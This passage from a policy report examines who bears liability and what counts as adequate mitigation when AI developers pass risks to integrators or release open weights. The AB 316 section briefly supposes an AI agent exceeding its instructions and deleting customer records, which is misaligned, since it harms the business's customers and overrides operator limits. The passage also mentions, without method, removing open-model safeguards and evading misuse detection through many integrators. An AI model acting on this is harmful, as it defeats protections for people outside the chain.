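The directive also helps people prove their claims. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include internal tests showing that the developer knew about a fault. If a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes the product defective unless the company proves otherwise. Once the high-risk rules apply, a breach of Article 9 would probably trigger this presumption.

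Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property or data that they don't use purely for work. The water company therefore can't use it to recover its losses from an AI-assisted attack. A customer who fell ill from the company's water could claim, but would have to show that the attacker's model was defective and that the defect caused the illness.

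### The case against Character.AI and Google

A lawsuit has given American courts a chance to apply product liability law to a language model and its supplier. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google.

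Character.AI's founders had worked on language models at Google before starting the company. Garcia alleged that Google's technology was a component of Character.AI and that Google had helped build it into the app. Google replied that it hadn't designed or run the app.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed. She treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's claims about the app's design, such as its lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. She wasn't ready to rule that the chatbots' outputs were protected speech.

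She also let the component claim against Google go forward, because Garcia had plausibly alleged that Google played a substantial part in integrating its technology into the app and that the integration made the app defective. At that stage a court assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so the ruling didn't establish that Google had done this.

In January 2026, before a jury had decided Garcia's case, court filings showed that Character Technologies and Google had agreed to settle with her and several other families on undisclosed terms. Other claimants can still cite the ruling as an example, but it doesn't bind other courts, and the settlement isn't an admission that Google was liable.

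Google's alleged role also went well beyond that of an ordinary API supplier. A developer that sells the same access to 10,000 businesses and never sees their designs takes no substantial part in integrating the model into their products, though it could still be liable if the model was itself defective. When the developer sends engineers to help a large customer build its product, it does take a substantial part in the integration.

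A developer's help may make the customer's product safer, but it also exposes the developer to liability, much as Shell's advice to its distributors counted against Shell in the appeal court. A lawyer might therefore advise the developer not to help. A better rule would credit the developer for careful help and hold it liable for a bad design that it had a real part in choosing.

### Blaming the machine

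California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If an agent deletes a customer's records, for example, neither the model's developer nor the business that ran the agent can avoid a claim by arguing that the agent acted on its own.

AB 316 doesn't make either company automatically liable. Both can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. The developer could point out that the business gave the agent an administrator's password against the developer's advice. The business could reply that the developer knew the agent sometimes exceeded its instructions. The law focuses the dispute on what the people at each company did, but leaves the court to divide the fault.

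### What an indemnity can move

An indemnity is a promise by one company to cover another's losses. In API contracts, the developer and the customer often indemnify each other, as they have in OpenAI's.

Such a promise binds only the companies that made it. Suppose a European court awards the injured patient €2 million and finds both the software firm and the developer liable. The patient can collect all of it from the developer, which can then ask the firm to repay it under their contract. If the firm has only €300,000, the developer loses the other €1.7 million. The patient is paid in full only because the directive allowed a claim against the developer as well as the firm.

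But if the law gives the patient no claim against the developer, the patient would have to recover from the firm, and would get at most €300,000. The indemnity wouldn't help, because the developer would owe no damages for the firm to reimburse.

Indemnities can improve safety if the company that promises to pay can also prevent the harm. A software firm that has to cover claims over badly trained reviewers has a reason to train them better. But if the firm also covers claims over faults in the model, the developer has less reason to fix those faults, at least while its customers can afford to pay. The firm could ask for a narrower indemnity that covers its own design but not the model. A large hospital supplier might get one, but a five-person company would probably have to accept the developer's standard terms.

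## What would count as adequate mitigation when control passes to someone else?

A developer has to judge before a release whether the protection against a known risk is good enough, whereas liability rules mostly determine who pays after an accident. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) uses "mitigation" only for measures that make harm less likely or less severe, which excludes transferring or accepting a risk. Under this definition, a contract clause counts as mitigation only if it changes what somebody does.

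Regulators, developers and researchers have used or proposed four standards for deciding how much mitigation is enough:

- The residual risk stays below a fixed ceiling, whoever controls it.
- The risk is as low as reasonably practicable.
- The release adds no significant marginal risk.
- Each task goes to whoever has the information and the means to do it.

### A fixed ceiling

Some older industries set numerical limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

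A risk ceiling suits risks passed downstream because it applies regardless of who operates the safeguards. A developer that relies on integrators to run a filter has to count misuse through products without the filter toward the ceiling. But a ceiling also permits any release that stays below it, even if a cheap extra measure would prevent more harm.

The main difficulty is that nobody has agreed what to count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model contributes to one serious incident in every billion tasks. Even at that rate, 200 billion tasks a year would mean 200 incidents. If the developer has published the weights, it can't count the tasks. Capping each release's risk separately also doesn't limit the total risk. If ten models each carry an independent one-in-10,000 yearly chance of a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about one in 1,000.

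AI companies therefore mostly set their limits by what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues object that such thresholds show that a harm is possible but often leave out outside factors, such as who might want to cause it. The form of release also matters, because a model with a given score on a hacking test is less dangerous behind an API than as a file anyone can download.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is by staff of Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its own models' weights. They propose treating an open-weight model as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one, and judging it by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of it through further training. They point out that ordinary users don't need the skill to remove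 safeguards, because one professional team can do it and publish the result for everyone.

They don't specify how much lower the threshold should be, and they let it vary with "societal resilience", meaning how well a society can withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. This is reasonable in principle, because better defences make the same model less dangerous. But an average can hide the people who are worst protected. A developer could point to the strong defences of a country's banks while a water company with 15-year-old control software stayed as vulnerable as before.

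### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety regulation relies heavily on the principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This principle may also guide what counts as acceptable under the EU's AI Act.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that frontier AI developers should borrow more from this tradition when they write safety cases. Developers would first eliminate hazards where possible and reduce the rest. They would then document what they have done about each remaining risk, and a "risk owner" would decide whether to accept it or apply more resources.

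In their example, a developer can't remove every fact relevant to weapons from its training data, so it uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because that method is imperfect, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Training on human feedback can also make a model more likely to flatter its users. The owner may choose to accept this side effect, even though it is the users who are exposed to it.

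The idea of a risk owner is still useful because it separates people who can do something about a risk from those who merely suffer it. A security firm with special access to a model can own the risk of a stolen account because it can spend more on account security. The water company can't own the risk of an AI-assisted attack in this sense, because nobody asked it to accept the risk and it has no resources to add.

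Feakins and colleagues also criticise existing safety cases for frontier AI, which tend to argue that a model is safe because pre-release tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and the final tests are only part of the evidence. By the same reasoning, a developer should show what it did to design out a hazard before asking anyone downstream to deal with the remaining risk.

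ALARP sets no maximum level of risk, so on its own it permits a very dangerous release if every further improvement is expensive enough. The UK nuclear industry avoids this by combining ALARP with its two numerical limits. A plant whose risk falls between the limits must keep reducing it as far as is reasonably practicable.

The test is useful only if the developer applies it while it can still choose between offering the model through an API and releasing its weights, much as Shell could choose between drums and tankers. A developer that has already published the weights has so few steps left to take that it would pass almost automatically.

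Under ALARP, an open-weight developer might have to filter its training data. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted later malicious training far better than models patched after training, and performed no worse on unrelated tasks. If these results hold generally, a developer can hardly claim that filtering is impracticable. But OpenAI saw little benefit from filtering in gpt-oss, and Tse and colleagues accept that users can still give a model the missing information when they run it.

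The principle is also hard to apply to the largest harms. Feakins and colleagues note that if a release had even a tiny chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases the problem, because the owner can go ahead once further reductions would be grossly disproportionate. This doesn't quite work, since no amount of effort or expense is disproportionate to preventing an infinite loss. Applying ALARP requires a finite estimate of the harm, and nobody has a reliable one for these risks.

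### No significant marginal risk

Developers like this standard, particularly for open models. OpenAI used it for gpt-oss, alongside an absolute limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company framework that reserves its critical threshold for a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the company's threat scenarios. The company's lower thresholds depend on how much a model helps.

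Tse and colleagues use marginal risk to decide how much checking a release needs. An open model that exceeds the best closed ones gets the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that matches them gets standardised tests, and one well below them gets lighter treatment.

The standard permits any release that changes little, but how much a release changes depends on what it is compared with. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers compare a model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. Suppose a model scores 60 on a hacking test. Human experts score 70, the best rival 58, the developer's last model 45, and the tools available in 2021 score 10. The developer could truthfully report that its model scores lower than human experts, slightly higher than the best rival, a third higher than its own last model,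 or six times as high as the tools of 2021.

"Uniquely enable" has a similar weakness. If two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, neither model uniquely enables anything.

European transport regulators have a comparable rule that a new system should bring no more risk than the state of the art. The rule works well when a new train replaces an old one, but a new open-weight model usually doesn't replace anything, because people can keep using their copies of older models.

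An open model can add marginal risk even when an equally capable closed model already exists. If someone published a model as good at hacking as OpenAI's Astra, an attacker could download it and remove or avoid safeguards like the refusals, account checks and monitoring that come with Astra. Tse and colleagues recognise this when they lower the danger threshold for open models, but their testing tiers don't reflect it, because an open model that only matches the closed frontier gets less scrutiny than one that exceeds it.

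Small increases in risk also add up, which Ziosi and colleagues call a "boiling frog" dynamic. Evidence about marginal risk can show whether holding a model back would protect anyone, but it can't show that the total risk is tolerable.

### Whoever has the information and the means

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest version of the fourth standard. The University of California, Berkeley profile adds voluntary guidance for general-purpose models to NIST's framework. Under its guidance on roles, an organisation takes on a task if it has enough information and capability to act constructively, could develop them, or has substantially more of them than others in the value chain.

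For the model's developer, these tasks include:

- testing that requires direct access to the model or its training data
- identifying foreseeable misuse and taking precautions against it
- giving downstream companies the information they need to manage their own risks

A company that builds on the model works out the risks of its use, asks for more information when needed, and reports serious flaws and incidents to the developer. If it trains the model further, it should also consider the guidance for developers.

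Under this wording, a developer that could build a monitoring system must still monitor for misuse, even if it hasn't built one. If nobody can control a risk completely, the task falls to whoever can do substantially more than the others. When an attacker spreads requests over 30 integrators' products, for instance, the developer is usually in the best position to notice.

But even if the work is divided well and everyone in the chain does their job properly, the remaining risk could still be high. Barrett and colleagues therefore also ask organisations to set their own limits on the risk they will tolerate. It is fair that people outside the chain get no tasks, but they also have no say over the limits.

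It is also hard to find out who relies on whom. Ziosi and colleagues report that there is no standard method for listing an AI system's dependencies or for identifying who is responsible where one company's product meets another's, and that this creates blind spots at those points.

An open-weight release also changes who is able to control the model. A developer could publish its weights and then correctly claim that users are now better placed to do so. Barrett and colleagues guard against this by asking for a staged release, in which the developer first offers the model in closed or restricted form. It publishes the weights only after enough time has passed without substantial harm and it is sufficiently confident in its risk management. This is a good precaution, but a year without substantial harm while the model is available only through a filtered API is weak evidence about what people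 will do once they can remove the filters.

### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked experts who should deal with 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to cyberattacks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers in between.

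The researchers recruited 272 panel members from 37 countries through invitations, referrals and a public form. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 members completed all of them. After each round, members saw how the others had answered and why, and could change their own ratings. They rated only risks they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

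The panel rated responsibility for 24 risks on a scale from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly all of the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies did on most. People affected by AI who don't necessarily use it mostly received 2 to 3, even though the panel considered them among the most vulnerable. One member explained that such people "lack both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

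These ratings are opinions and don't show that developers can reduce the risks, because the survey didn't ask which measures work. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may also worry about it more than other experts, and 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues describe the disagreement over responsibility as "largely normative", so more data wouldn't settle it.

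The scale also combines how far someone ought to act, how able they are to act, and how much they contribute to the harm. These can differ after an open-weight release, when the developer has contributed to a harm but can no longer prevent it. Since several parties can score 5 for the same risk, the ratings don't show how to divide the work between them. Saeri and colleagues warn that when many parties share responsibility, none of them may take it. They would leave the main responsibility with developers and governments, and treat everyone else's precautions as extra layers of protection.

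The same survey illustrates how far AI is from an aviation-style ceiling. The panel's mean estimate was a 21.5% chance that, if companies and governments carried on as usual, dangerous AI capabilities would by 2030 cause a catastrophe such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. But members disagreed sharply about such extreme outcomes. A developer that had to prove its risk was below one in 10,000 would have no agreed way to do so.

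### Six questions about a passed-on risk

The laws and cases on machines, chemicals, waste and AI deal with many of the same problems. The six questions below are this report's own synthesis of those laws and cases, and no statute or court uses this list.

1. Could the developer have removed the risk at reasonable cost? European machinery law and American law on defective designs both ask a version of this.
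2. Does the recipient know about the risk? The supplier in the asbestos case lost partly because the evidence didn't show that its customer knew how dangerous crocidolite was.
3. Can the recipient control it? Many farmers couldn't find the hours to spray dicamba as the label required.
4. Does the recipient have a duty to control it? Each holder of commercial waste in the UK has one, but the county in the ski-resort case was free to do nothing about wood stoves.
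5. Can the developer detect a failure and withdraw access? American hazardous-waste rules provide for detection with a form that confirms delivery, and the EU's code of practice expects developers to restrict or recall a model if necessary.
6. Does the risk endanger outsiders? Most of the AT&T customers whose records thieves took from Snowflake had no part in the decision to leave the second login check off.

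Adding up the answers would be misleading, because the recipient's knowledge matters much less if the developer could reasonably have removed the risk. In that case, the developer should have removed it. If it couldn't, it can rely on the recipient only when that party knows about the risk, can control it and has a duty to do so. The bus company in *Scarangella* had the knowledge and the control. *Bexiga* shows that a duty alone may achieve nothing, since the employer was legally required to guard its presses but Bexiga's press had no guard.

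Some recipients will fail even under good conditions, so the developer also needs a way to notice failures and respond to them. If outsiders are in danger, every other answer must meet a higher standard, because a warning or an indemnity between two companies does not help those outsiders.

The questions help decide whether a developer may count other people's precautions when it claims to be below a risk ceiling. They don't replace the ceiling, because a risk can also be low enough that the developer doesn't need to rely on anyone.

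### Three releases compared

The table applies the questions to one hazard, the use of the model to break into other people's networks. The answers for the two hosted releases describe the usual arrangement and would change with the contract.

| Question | API with safeguards the customer can't disable | Trusted access with some safeguards lifted | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could the developer have removed the risk at reasonable cost? | Only partly; stricter filters would also block honest security work | Partly, by keeping the filters on, but defenders would lose the help they need | Partly, by offering only an API, but users would lose private copies |
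| Does the recipient know about it? | In general terms, but it can't see attacks spread across other customers | Yes; it applied for access because of these abilities | Integrators can read the model card; people who receive altered copies may not |
| Can the recipient control it? | Partly; it can add filters and close its users' accounts | Largely, by guarding accounts and supervising staff | Integrators can, in their own products; nobody can control an attacker's copy |
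| Does the recipient have a duty to? | Yes, by contract | Yes, by contract and the programme's rules | OpenAI recommends safeguards but doesn't check for them |
| Can the developer detect failure and withdraw access? | Usually, unless a cloud host or privacy terms hide the traffic | Usually, though an attack can look like authorised testing | No, except for copies it runs itself |
| Does it endanger outsiders? | Yes | Yes, though many also benefit from repaired software | Yes, for as long as copies exist |
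| Verdict | Adequate if the misuse that gets through is rare enough | Adequate for a limited group under close monitoring | Defensible only because the model's abilities were limited |

The API does best on these questions because the developer keeps most of the control and passes on little. However, the questions measure control, and a well-controlled service can still do a lot of damage if enough people use it. Suppose users send a million forbidden hacking requests a year. If the model refuses 91.5% of them, as Astra did in tests, and other safeguards catch 99% of the rest, 850 still get through. Whether the mitigation is adequate therefore depends on what people can do with those 850 answers, which the developer would have to estimate. If the estimate turns out to be wrong, the developer can at least tighten the API's filters for everyone.

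The weak point of trusted access is the number of organisations involved. Anthropic's Project Glasswing had about 150 by June 2026. If each had an independent 1% chance a year of losing control of an account, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78%. Whoever took over that account would have a model without the usual filters, so one failure could cause more harm than a failure on the ordinary API. A developer should therefore plan for a stolen account. It could limit what each partner can do, as Anthropic does with its code-scanning product, and practise closing accounts quickly. If the developer can't tell an attack from authorised testing in time, trusted access should no longer count as adequate mitigation.

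Some critics instead object that vetting favours large organisations and leaves small defenders with weaker tools. Wider access would help some of them but also create more accounts to steal. The same calculation gives more than 99% for 500 organisations.

Both sides can object to the verdict on gpt-oss. Someone worried about misuse could point out that OpenAI's tests date from August 2025 and that attackers can keep improving their methods. That criticism is fair, so a finding of low capability needs a wide safety margin. The verdict also concerns severe harm, and for smaller crimes the release depended much more on precautions OpenAI couldn't enforce.

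Supporters of open models have a more fundamental objection. Developers can't withdraw any open-weight model once it is released, so a regulator who treated that as disqualifying would ban them all. Tse and colleagues add to the benefits Brooks described, noting that researchers can study an open model's internal workings, which an API doesn't allow, and that communities can adapt it to languages large companies neglect. Strict duties on the original developer would put all these benefits at risk.

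Barrett and colleagues reply that many of the benefits don't require the strongest models to be downloadable. Outside experts can examine a model under supervised access, and smaller open models are enough for many uses. But neither option helps a hospital that needs a very capable model and can't send patients' records to another company.

Staged release is a compromise. Tse and colleagues report that vetted security partners first tested GLM-5.3 in controlled settings. The developer then widened access and offered an API, and released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Each stage gave the developer a chance to stop, but releasing the weights gave up control permanently. The example would be more persuasive if it included the test result that would have led the developer to withhold them.

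The objection is strongest for models whose worst realistic use is minor, because upstream duties would be a heavy burden and prevent little harm. Tse and colleagues would allow full release when the risk is broadly acceptable even after someone has removed the safeguards. Applying the six questions gives much the same result, since such a developer isn't relying on anyone downstream. The loss of openness would be just as real for a model with Astra's capabilities. A judgement of whether it was reasonable to keep the model behind an API should weigh that loss alongside the losses of the people whose networks an attacker could enter.
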